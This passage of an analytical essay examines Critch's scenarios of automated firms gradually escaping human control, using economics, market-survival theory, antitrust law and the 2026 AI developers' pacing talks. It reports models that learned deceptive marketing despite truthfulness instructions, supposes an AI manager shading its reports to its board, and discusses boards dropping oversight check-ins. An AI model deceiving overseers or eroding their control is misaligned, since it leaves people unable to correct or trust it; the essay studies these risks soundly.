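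*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its programming agent, Claude Code, reported that new users let the agent act without approving its individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions of experience, the figure was more than 40 per cent. Like the directors in Critch's account, experienced users drop this form of check-in more often.

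However, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent among new users. They seem to have switched to a different kind of supervision, in which they watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, like the board that deliberates while its AI carries on. This suits programming, where a user can usually see a mistake within minutes and undo it. The finding is less informative about a company that signs a thousand contracts in a morning. The comparison is also between different groups of users, and people who are comfortable letting software run by itself may be the ones who keep using it.

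### Whether the market pays for obedience

Critch expected large technology companies to keep trying to make their AI systems do what the companies want, because disobedient products are bad for business. He therefore advised researchers to work on cooperation between companies, where he thought an additional researcher could do more good. He said he would change his mind if companies worth trillions of dollars stopped trying to make their AI systems obey them.

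Critch argued that companies would release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, which is a much lower bar than being safe in an economy full of such systems. Each part of the web is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. Christiano agreed that the bar might be too low, but concluded that this was a reason to do more alignment research. He argued that customers will often be happy with a system that seems to do a good job, keeps the board content and passes every audit that people can understand. If such a system is misaligned, the market will not expose the problem in time.

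Competition can also reward disobedience directly. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, using the preferences of simulated customers, voters and users as feedback. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

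The audiences in this experiment were themselves language models, so real customers might react differently. A real company might also lose more from a lawsuit than it gained from the extra sales. Critch's AI manager honestly tells the directors what they will lose if they stop checking. But the experiment suggests that a manager trained on whatever wins customers may have learned to slightly distort the truth, and it would use the same skills when writing its report to the board.

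## Whether firms that spend on people must lose to firms that only reinvest

A firm that serves its owners has to pay them part of its earnings, which a firm that pays nobody can spend on growth. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argued that entities that use their resources only to acquire more tend to win against entities that want something for its own sake, such as people having good relationships with their children. If he is right, obedient AI managers only delay the stories' ending, because the firms that serve people will own less and less of the economy.

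Paul Christiano agreed that firms that only reinvest would win, but he thought they would do so too slowly for the effect to matter much, unless alignment turns out to be hard. Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but he expected entities that care only about power to pull ahead quickly in the early years of automation.

### What a lower savings rate costs

In Christiano's example, everyone else saves 99 per cent on average and you save 95 per cent. He wrote that your share of the economy falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. He didn't show the calculation, and the exact answer depends on how saving turns into growth.

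The simplest method applies the difference once per doubling. Each time the economy doubles, you keep 95 parts of your wealth where the others keep 99. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, so your share falls to

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^{13.3} \approx 0.58$$

of what it was. This is Christiano's "about half".

Alternatively, wealth can grow continuously, in proportion to the part of income that its owner saves. If capital earns a return of $r$, the others grow at a rate of $0.99r$ and you grow at $0.95r$. When they have grown $G$-fold, you have grown $G^{0.95/0.99}$-fold, and your share has fallen to

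$$G^{\,0.95/0.99\,-\,1} = 10{,}000^{-0.0404} \approx 0.69.$$

In both versions you end up thousands of times richer than you started. Your loss is only relative to people who saved more.

Christiano's "slowly" is relative to how much the economy grows, rather than to how many years pass. An economy takes about 312 years to grow 10,000-fold at 3 per cent a year, but about 41 years at 25 per cent. An automated economy growing that fast could therefore complete the growth in his example within a working life, though you would still keep more than half of your original share.

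### Why a slower firm loses much more

Suppose a firm spends nothing extra on people but keeps them involved in a way that halves its growth rate. While its rivals grow 10,000-fold, it grows only 100-fold, so its size relative to theirs falls to 1/100 of what it was.

A firm that permanently spends half its income while its rivals save everything also grows half as fast, so the continuous formula gives the same result. Spending and delay therefore do the same damage if they reduce the growth rate by the same fraction. Christiano's example is mild because saving 95 per cent instead of 99 reduces the growth rate by only about 4 per cent.

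Spending on people has an advantage over delay because it need not grow with the firm. A thousand shareholders need roughly the same amount of food when their company is a hundred times larger. If a growing firm pays them a fixed sum each year, that sum becomes a smaller part of its income, and the firm's growth rate catches up with its rivals'. The table shows what remains of a firm's relative share in each case. The last two rows assume that the rivals save everything.

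| What the firm does | Rivals grow 10,000-fold | Rivals grow 100-million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% against 99%, applied once per doubling | 58% | 33% |
| Saves 95% against 99%, continuous growth | 69% | 48% |
| Pays people a fixed sum, at first half of its income | 50% | 50% |
| Grows half as fast | 1% | 0.01% |

The firm that pays a fixed sum loses half of its starting share and then stops losing. Most of the loss comes early, and by the time its rivals have grown tenfold, the firm is down to 55 per cent of its starting share. This early loss fits Critch's worry about the early years better than anything he wrote in the thread, because people's needs take up the largest part of income when the economy is still small. If those needs took 90 per cent of the firm's income at the start, its share would settle at 10 per cent of its starting level.

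The loss in this calculation also has a limit, whereas a firm that always grows more slowly than its rivals keeps falling further behind. Critch's claim is therefore strongest if keeping people involved slows a firm permanently. The board's check-ins could have this effect in a business where the speed of decisions limits growth. If dropping them made a firm grow 15 times as fast, a firm that kept them would less than double in size while its rivals grew 10,000-fold. But few businesses can grow as fast as they can make decisions, since they also have to build factories and find customers. Neither Critch nor Christiano estimated how large the speed penalty would be.

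People slow a firm down by controlling its decisions, whether or not they receive any of its income. A fully automated company could let machines make every decision and still pay its shareholders a dividend without slowing down. People who gave up control to keep their income would depend on the company's AI to keep paying them, or on someone outside the company who could force it to.

### Growing first and paying people later

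A firm might avoid even the small cost of a lower savings rate by postponing its spending. Christiano referred Critch to an essay by Carl Shulman that makes this argument about civilisations spreading through space. Shulman compares the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives, with the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible.

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They could send out the same self-copying probes and start making people happy only after arriving at the most distant galaxies they could reach. The probes would only need an added instruction to do this. Since each probe already carries an enormous amount of information, Shulman estimated that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind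 while the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years.

Shulman's argument works only if the race ends. If there were endless unclaimed galaxies, any speed difference would eventually give the faster civilisation nearly everything. But because the universe is expanding, only a limited region is reachable, and the Locusts run out of galaxies before their tiny lead matters. The instruction must also survive copying, and Shulman expected error-correcting codes to prevent mutations like those that change living things.

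The economist Robin Hanson agreed in a comment that this strategy could work, but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader doubted that the Eudaimonians would ever get to stop, because they might have to spend everything defending what they had taken.

Shulman shows that an entity's final goal need not reduce its growth, but his argument applies only partly to firms. His Eudaimonians can postpone happiness because the people who will enjoy it do not exist yet, whereas a company's shareholders have living expenses every year. The shareholders could still postpone most of their spending and live on a small fixed sum until growth slowed.

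But for decades, a company that will pay its owners later behaves just like one that never will, because both reinvest nearly everything. Shareholders could not tell from the accounts which kind they owned, and by the time the difference showed, a company that won't pay might be too powerful for them to stop. The end of the race is also less comfortable for people on Earth than in Shulman's universe, since firms here may stop growing because they have run out of land and water, which people need too.

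### Which investors survive in a market

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied a closely related question about investors instead of firms. They examined who "survives" and who "vanishes" in an economy where people with different preferences and beliefs trade under uncertainty. A person vanishes if their consumption shrinks towards zero in the long run.

Their main result holds for any Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In such an outcome, a person's survival depends only on their beliefs and their discount factor, which measures how much they value consumption next year compared with this year. Patient people with accurate beliefs survive, regardless of what else they want.

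This supports Critch in one respect. If two investors have the same beliefs, the less patient one eventually vanishes from the market, however small the difference in patience. An entity that never spends anything resembles an investor with a discount factor of 1, the most patient possible.

The loss can also be faster than Christiano's example suggests. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about preferences, an investor with a discount factor of 0.95 spends 5 per cent of their wealth each year, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 spends 1 per cent. The first investor's wealth then halves relative to the second's about every 17 years. Christiano used similar percentages, but of income rather than wealth. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, spending 5 per cent of wealth uses up about all the income.

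The result favours Christiano in another respect. He had asked Critch why people who want power for its own sake should outgrow people who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. According to the theorem, they don't. A patient investor who plans to spend everything on hospitals in a hundred years does as well as an equally patient one who plans to buy more factories.

The theorem applies only to complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. No real economy has these. A worker cannot sell their wages for the next forty years, or buy insurance against every technology that might replace them. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets preferences can matter for survival too, and the market may no longer favour people with accurate beliefs. Caring investors are therefore no longer guaranteed to do as well as others, but it doesn't follow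 that ruthless ones do better. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley found that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader who meets them may still vanish.

Inaccurate beliefs may be a bigger problem for human investors than impatience. Suppose an automated investor knows that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, while a person thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. Each divides their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs. If the event happens, the person's wealth falls by 17 per cent relative to the automated investor's. If it doesn't, the person gains 25 per cent. Over many such bets, the person's relative wealth shrinks by an average of about 2 per cent per bet, halving roughly every 34 bets.

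That 2 per cent is the relative entropy between the true odds and the person's beliefs, a standard measure of how wrong the beliefs are. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses the same measure to determine which investment rules survive, and also studies traders who learn from experience but make small mistakes. An automated investor that bets every day could leave the person in the example far behind within a year. The obvious response is for the person to let an AI invest for them. They would then keep up if the AI really served their interests, which again depends on whether obedient AI is possible.

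### Firms that pay nobody

In Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the losers are the firms that pay households. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, describes an economy with extremely capable AI, very little political control over markets, and no technical failure of alignment. Firms grow by using the earnings they retain, which for all firms together are

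$$RE = F - wL - (i + \delta)K - g.$$

Here $F$ is output, $w$ is the wage, $L$ is labour and $K$ is capital. Households receive $i$ in dividends and interest on each unit of capital, which wears out at rate $\delta$. Net taxes are $g$. Everything people receive as workers, owners or citizens appears with a minus sign. Competition favours firms that retain more, so Pueyo expects it to push these payments down, whatever goals the programmers gave the firms' AI.

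Pueyo allows that people might remain cheaper than machines for some jobs, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while many machines need scarce minerals. These workers would earn just enough to survive and work. Human owners would do no better, because firms that have no effective owner or belong to other firms would probably outcompete those that pay profits to households. Pueyo compares people who live on such profits to parasites, but natural parasites make up for high death rates by reproducing intensively, and human shareholders have no similar way to persist.

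The equation gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength. Suppose that ownerless firms start with 1 per cent of all capital and reinvest everything, while the other firms reinvest 95 per cent of their earnings. The ownerless firms would have to grow about $10^{40}$-fold to catch up under the continuous formula, which no planet could support. If the other firms reinvested only half of their earnings, the ownerless firms would catch up after growing about 10,000-fold. Pueyo's conclusion therefore depends on how much firms pay out, which the thought experiment leaves unspecified.

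The equation also counts a dividend as lost to the firms even when the shareholder reinvests it. If a pensioner uses a dividend to buy new shares in another company, that company can build a factory with the money. For firms as a group, the relevant loss is what households consume. This may be much less than firms pay them, especially if a few very rich families own most of the shares.

Ownerless firms would also be hard to create. Investors put money into a company because they expect some back, so a firm that promised never to pay anyone would have trouble raising money. It would have to start with a gift, or with software that ended up holding its own money, like the DAOs in version 1d. An existing company could not easily become ownerless by buying back its shares, because each buyback leaves the remaining shareholders owning more of the company, and it still has a human owner until the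 last of them sells. As the buybacks continue, ownership becomes concentrated among the households that spend least.

That leaves out anyone with no shares to begin with. Christiano's example is about how fast your share of the economy shrinks, and 69 per cent of nothing is nothing. If machines replace labour, people without capital also lose their wages, even if every firm faithfully serves its owners. They would need income from the state or from generous owners. (Taxes could move far more money than the savings gap does, but whether governments could still collect them is a matter for the discussion of law.)

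Nick Bostrom had argued that if the economy becomes astronomically large, even a tiny fraction of it would make everyone rich. Pueyo's strongest point is that this fails if the growth happens outside food production, such as in online services, while food still depends on limited land. Food would then become more expensive, as in the example of the factory and the farm that need the same river, and a tiny fraction of total income would buy only a tiny amount of it.

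This is also the best objection to the fixed sum in the table, because food may become more expensive even if the thousand shareholders eat the same amount. If the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, feeding them costs a constant part of the firm's income instead of a shrinking one, and the firm's relative share keeps falling. The effect could still be weak. If food takes 1 per cent of income forever and rivals spend nothing on it, the firm keeps about 91 per cent of its relative share while its rivals grow 10,000-fold. The effect becomes serious when food takes a large part of income, as it already does for poor households.

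### A subculture devoted to efficiency

When Christiano asked where the early advantage of ruthless entities would come from, Critch answered with a story about two societies, A and B, that both want to preserve human values.

1. A subculture inside A begins to put efficient business above human values. It changes things so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to agree on rules against it.
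2. The subculture comes to dominate public debate in A. It makes A more productive than B, for example by building fully automated companies.
3. A begins to dominate B, or at least to threaten it. By then, A's leaders have little power left to suppress the subculture.
4. B allows a similar subculture to grow so that it can keep up.
5. The people in these subcultures gain more and more power, until they lose control as well, by choice or through carelessness.

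The AI systems in this story do what the members of the subculture want, so the disaster happens without an alignment failure. That was not clearly true of the Production Web stories. But like Critch's 2024 forecast, this story depends on people who accept the replacement of humanity and gain power during it, so competition alone does not cause the disaster.

Critch stressed that the advantages at each step are too small to alarm a regulator but add up over time. If A's economy grows at 4 per cent a year and B's at 3 per cent, A gains about 10 per cent on B in ten years and 62 per cent in fifty, which would be enough to worry B's generals even if no single year had looked unusual.

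Christiano asked why A's subculture would grow faster in the first place. Critch agreed that this was the crux and replied that people in B who want more influence will often find it easiest to invest in the subculture's companies or to copy them. This spreads the subculture's way of doing things, and its members have a reason to hide where it leads. Christiano accepted that the subculture would have an advantage once others were copying it, but he still saw no explanation of its initial lead.

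He was right that copying explains how a lead spreads but not where it comes from. B can also adopt efficient methods without adopting indifference to people. For example, a pension fund in B can buy shares in A's automated companies and spend the dividends on pensioners in B, or B can build the same factories as A and use them to produce medicine. The exception is a method that is efficient because nobody has to approve its decisions. B cannot copy that and keep human approval, so Critch's second argument also depends on how much human control reduces growth.

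### Whether profit-seekers cooperate better than people do

Critch also expected the subcultures to win because they could coordinate better. He cited a suggestion by the computer engineer Wei Dai that groups with shared values may outcompete groups without them for this reason, and that AI may make this more important. Human societies want many different things and quarrel over them. Critch thought the parts of A and B devoted to production would work together so well that they would overwhelm the societies they came from.

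An example with invented numbers shows how shared values could raise firms' profits. One firm makes a part for 2 dollars, and another turns each part into a finished product at no extra cost. Each is the only seller of what it makes. At a price of $p$ dollars, customers buy $10 - p$ units of the product. If each firm sets its price to maximise its own profit, the part sells for 6 dollars and the product for 8. Customers buy 2 units, and the firms earn 8 and 4 dollars, or 12 in total. If both firms cared only about their joint profit, the first would sell the part at its cost of 2 dollars and the second would charge 6 for the product. Customers would buy 4 units, and the firms would earn 16 dollars in total.

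Sharing values thus raises this pair's profit by a third, and customers benefit as well. Christiano objected that firms in the Production Web don't share values in this sense. Two firms that each want more profit for themselves have the same *kind* of goal, like two people who each want the last piece of cake. A monopolist in the web would charge the other firms whatever price earned it the most. Likewise, his American widget-makers would sell their methods to Chinese rivals, not give them away.

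Selfish firms can still get the extra profit through the kind of deal Critch suggested for two monopolies. The first firm could sell the part at cost and charge a fixed fee of 10 dollars. It would then have 10 dollars and its partner 6, so both would be better off than before. But firms that serve their shareholders would have the same reason to make this deal, so skilful bargaining gives automated firms an advantage over slow human ones, whether or not they are selfish.

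Dai's premise would apply if many firms ran copies of one AI system that cared about total production, regardless of which firm produced it. These firms could share methods and sell to one another at cost, and they might outgrow firms that had to haggle. But a manager that gave its firm's know-how to a rival for this reason would be working against its own board.

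## Why law, regulation and agreements between firms do not stop the process

People harmed by an automated firm can sue it, ask for a law against what it does, or urge it and its rivals to slow down together. As a last resort, a government can shut it down. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, all of these measures fail. Critch gives a different reason for each, and some are much weaker than others.

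### Courts and low prices

In Critch's account, the courts fail to stop the process because US antitrust law, the law against monopolies and cartels, relies on the consumer welfare standard. Under this standard, a judge asks whether a company's conduct has made buyers worse off through higher prices, lower output, poorer quality or slower innovation. The legal scholar Robert Bork popularised the standard in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and American courts still broadly follow it.

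A household that would pay up to 10 dollars for a product gains 4 dollars by buying it for 6. If an automated firm then sells the same product for 2 dollars, the gain doubles to 8. If the firm's factory dries up a farmer's well, an antitrust court would not count that loss, because the farmer does not suffer it as a buyer of the product.

Plaintiffs must also show what they would have had without the conduct they are suing over. In 2026 the federal judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit by consumers who said that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), they had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without those deals. Anyone suing the Production Web would have to show what the economy would have been like without it.

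But a low price does not protect a company from every antitrust case. The US government won one case against Google over its search engine, which is free to use, and another over its advertising technology, whose customers are publishers and advertisers. The time a case takes looks like the bigger problem. The government brought the advertising case in January 2023, and the court found against Google in April 2025 and chose the remedies in September 2026. It ordered Google to change its conduct but did not make it sell its ad exchange, and Google plans to appeal. In version 1a, most firms in the web replace all their workers within a few years, so the economy could be very different by the time a case that long ended.

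Even a fast court could do little under antitrust law, because that law protects competition and the firms in the web compete hard. If each of them prefers fast partners for its own reasons, there is no monopoly and no conspiracy. Critics of how courts apply antitrust law, such as Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, want judges to consider market structure and harm to workers and suppliers as well as prices. California has moved a little in this direction with a law, in force from 2027, that also covers companies that abuse their power as buyers. Such changes help a supplier that one giant company mistreats, but they would not help much when a thousand rivals each take a little water from the same river.

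### Lawsuits that have nothing to do with prices

A farmer who blamed a factory for his dry well would sue for nuisance or under water law, not antitrust law, though Critch writes as if antitrust were the main law on corporate harm. The judge would ask who took the water and what right they had to it, and the price of the factory's goods would not be a defence.

He might still struggle to prove which firm did the damage, though courts have occasionally allowed claims without that proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not tell which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed claims against each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. Most courts have not adopted this rule, but a version for water would be easier to apply, since an inspector can measure how much each factory pumps.

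Shareholders can also sue their own directors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board that orders its AI manager to stop reporting could face a similar suit. But the duty is light, and directors who make an honest effort to stay informed usually win, even if they understand little of what they read.

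In December 2026 the US Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on automated authority. It creates no new crime, and it matters only to companies that prosecutors are already investigating. But it applies to ordinary firms that use AI, like those in Critch's stories, and it gives them and their rivals the same reason to keep some check-ins.

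The step in Critch's story where the courts can do nothing is unconvincing as written. He could have argued more convincingly that courts act after the damage is done, one case at a time, and that people enjoying cheap goods rarely sue.

### Regulators and the countries that undercut them

In version 1c, regulators demand detailed reports and still cannot follow what the firms are doing. They may not need to understand the firms to limit the harm. For example, a hydrologist can see that a water table is falling, and an inspector can put a meter on every pump, even if nobody understands the contracts behind the pumping. Critch and Russell cite food regulation as a precedent. Traces of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health without anyone noticing a problem with a single meal, so regulators test products and make shops keep legible records. They add that the United States had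 no comparable regulator for algorithms when they wrote.

Regulators also need political support. Critch and Russell compare the automated firms with oil and tobacco companies, which people built and then found very hard to regulate because the companies interfered with regulators. The comparison fits the middle of the story, when the firms are rich and popular. Such resistance can weaken, though, since many countries eventually restricted tobacco.

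Critch's other explanation is competition between countries. Some countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Something like this has happened in American company law. A business can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from incorporation fees. After Tesla and several other companies moved their legal homes to Texas or Nevada, Delaware changed its law in March 2025 in ways that make it harder for shareholders to inspect company records and to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

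Christiano guessed that low-tax countries were supposed to win in Critch's story, but he thought differences in tax would take even longer to have an effect than differences in savings rates. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, the average corporate tax rate across the world's countries fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to under 24 per cent in 2024. At that pace, the rate halves about every sixty years. But in rich countries, corporate taxes still bring in at least as large a share of national income as they did in 1980.

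Governments have also tried to limit tax competition. In 2021 more than 130 countries accepted a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. The minimum still exists, but in 2025 the United States, the strongest participant, got the other G7 countries to agree to exempt American companies from much of it.

How easily a firm can escape a rule depends on what the rule covers. A company can avoid a law about how it is managed by moving its headquarters. A limit on pumping water from a river is much less vulnerable to foreign competition, because a company cannot move the river. A rule about products sold in a country also applies to foreign firms. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has documented a "Brussels effect", in which companies all over the world adopt European standards because they want to sell to Europeans. That effect would weaken as the production loop closed,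 because a firm that sells mostly to other automated firms depends less on European customers.

The European Union has postponed some of its AI rules. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission said the technical standards companies need to comply were late and countries had been slow to set up supervisors. It also presented the change as part of a package that would cut costs and make European business more competitive.

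Critch's theory predicts the talk of competitiveness. But late standards would have caused trouble even if Europe had no rivals, and the same amendment added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery. The delay is therefore weak evidence for a race between jurisdictions and better evidence for a simpler point in the stories, that rules take longer to write than software.

### Why boards cannot agree to slow down

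Each board in Critch's comments wishes the others would restore their check-ins, and he names antitrust law as one reason they never agree to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to work more slowly looks much like an agreement to produce less.

A good motive does little to protect an agreement between firms from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Courts could treat boards that agreed to slow down for humanity's sake the same way.

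The law still lets companies jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, and obeying such a rule is not conspiracy. It also lets each board slow down by itself and hope that others follow, though its company would lose business while it waited. Antitrust law therefore explains why the boards have no private treaty, but not why they don't ask their government for a rule together. Firms would also have a reason to avoid a treaty, since in Falk and Tsoukalas's model every member of a pact would rather be the firm that stayed out.

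### The AI developers' attempt in 2026

The companies that develop AI models spent much of 2026 discussing an agreement of this kind. They are competitors who say they would like to slow down together, so their experience is the nearest real test of the bargaining failure Critch describes. But most of the firms in his stories buy AI to run a business in construction or utilities, while these companies want to slow down research on more powerful models.

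In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every developer had such a rule, none would pause in a close race, and a leader that did pause would resume once the others caught up.

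In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", because they wanted the government to support a worldwide effort to slow down automated AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Critch's directors wish for something very similar, but the employees said it in public and asked for help.

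Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes his plan as three escalating steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with access much like an employee's, then coordination across the industry, and then coordination between countries. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the essay the same day. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the industry talks or at least permit them, and according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* he asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust rules.

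Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four. According to Huamani, they accept that any one company may slow down for safety but say that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. In Critch's story, consumers' interests keep people from suing companies that produce too much, whereas here they are the basis for suing companies that propose to produce less. So far the subscribers have only filed a complaint, and they still have to show that public statements of support amounted to an agreement.

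Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks the companies' worry is reasonable. A court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that the big companies wanted to keep newcomers out. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Khan and the current and a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. None of them saw a need for an exemption, though they did see room for cooperation on safety.

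The officials and the developers were partly talking about different things. In 2014 the US government told companies that they could normally share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. Sharing reports of dangerous model behaviour would be similar. Mondaq explains that agreeing when to release a model or how fast to improve it is different, because the companies compete on those things. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, the talks had been going on for several weeks.

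Stanley Woodward, head of the antitrust division, said on 17 September that any developer with a concern could have a meeting. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that nobody had asked for one, although his department was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. By 7 October, however, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

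A bill by the senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI developers limited antitrust protection to exchange information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. It would not cover an agreement on the speed of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, says that the bill had become part of the annual defence bill. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown needs special protection or fits within existing law.

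On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, support an internal verification team, accept an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all this. The newsletter article *Incumbent Advantage* counts 308 words in the accord, with "should" throughout and no deadlines or penalties. It argues that the signatories were already doing these things and had publicly asked for more. Nothing in the accord would make a company go slower than its rivals.

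These events are consistent with both a bargaining failure and Ferguson's suspicion. A company may ask for common rules because it wants relief from competition or because it wants protection from newcomers. One could tell these motives apart by the rules the company accepts. A limit on the largest training runs would restrict the leaders most, while paperwork that takes fifty lawyers would hurt a small rival more. The accord is weak evidence for either motive because its signatories give up almost nothing.

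The developers also had an unusually easy task, because there are only six of them and their chief executives can meet in one room. Six companies form 15 pairs, whereas ten thousand companies that use AI form about 50 million. If six firms that all feared their own product could not reach a binding deal in a few months, ten thousand construction and utility companies are unlikely to reach one without a law.

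But those thousands might not have to agree among themselves. In the stories, a small number of vendors supply the management software, and they could make it always stop for the board before an irreversible decision. Each vendor would be tempted to sell a version without the stop, so the vendors would need an agreement or a rule of their own. That is hard to arrange among perhaps ten companies, but still much easier than among all their customers.

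### Whether AI agents make bargaining cheap

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about bargains in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can bargain their way out of harmful side effects if their rights are clear and bargaining takes no time or money. Bargaining usually takes too much time or money, but Krier argues that AI agents could negotiate on people's behalf with so little of either that many of these deals become possible.

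In an invented example, a factory earns 30,000 dollars a year by using a river, which costs each of 1,000 households 50 dollars, or 50,000 in total. If every household pays the factory 40 dollars to stop, the factory gains 10,000 dollars and the households together gain another 10,000. If negotiating costs 25 dollars per household, the total of 25,000 exceeds the combined gain of 20,000, so the deal isn't worth making and the factory keeps using the river. If AI agents can negotiate for 10 cents per household, the total falls to 100 dollars and the deal is worth making.

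Non-binding talks do not remove the temptation to let others pay, because a household that refuses saves 40 dollars and still keeps the river if the rest go ahead. The agents could write a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but then any household could hold out for better terms. The outcome also depends on who owns the water. If the households owned it, the factory would have to offer them at least 50,000 dollars for something worth 30,000 to it, so it would leave the river alone and nobody would need to pay. If the factory owns it, people who have lost their wages may have nothing to offer.

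Krier's argument addresses only one of the obstacles to an agreement among Critch's boards. Their AI managers could draft an agreement among ten thousand firms in an afternoon, but each firm would still have to check that the others were keeping it, which means exchanging private information about how they run their businesses. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains that two US appeals courts, in cases about pricing software, have focused on whether a program pools competitors' non-public data. Courts might be more lenient towards an agreement on oversight than towards one on hotel prices, but exchanging the information needed to enforce it could still make it look like a cartel. A government that wanted such agreements could solve this problem by supervising them.

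### Dependence and shutdown

If every earlier remedy has failed, a government can still try to stop the firms by force. In version 1c, officials conclude that this would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. How true that is depends on when the government acts. Suppose a country has 60 days' worth of food in storage and human farmers would need 300 days to bring in a replacement harvest. If the government shuts down the automated firms when they supply 20 per cent of the food, the stores can cover the shortfall for the full 300 days. If it acts ten years later, when they supply 90 per cent, the stores last 67 days and people starve.

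A government can, however, take control of a company without switching it off. When an American bank fails, regulators often seize it on a Friday and reopen its branches on Monday under a new owner. A government could likewise remove the board of an automated water company, give its software new instructions and keep the pumps running. It would need people or programs that can run the company, and if the only programs available had the same faults as the old ones, the seizure would change little. Seizure therefore also becomes less effective over time, but it should remain an option for longer than shutdown.

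In the 2021 text, Critch describes the facilities as "well-defended" by then, but he doesn't explain why any government let builders and utilities acquire defences that could hold off its army. The retelling with Russell uses "secure" instead. The change is small but sensible. Dependence alone would make officials hesitate, and a construction company with an air-defence system would have worried them much earlier.

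### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman thought that governments would act long before this point. In a comment under Critch's post, he argued that power is concentrated in very few hands. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of over 40 trillion dollars, more than 20 trillion of it American. China had over 14 trillion, and he put the world economy at more than 130 trillion. By these figures, the US-led bloc and China together held about 42 per cent of the world's output. His world total seems to adjust for local prices while the other figures do not, and if all were measured the same way, the share would be closer to 60 per cent. The concentration is even greater in AI and computing.

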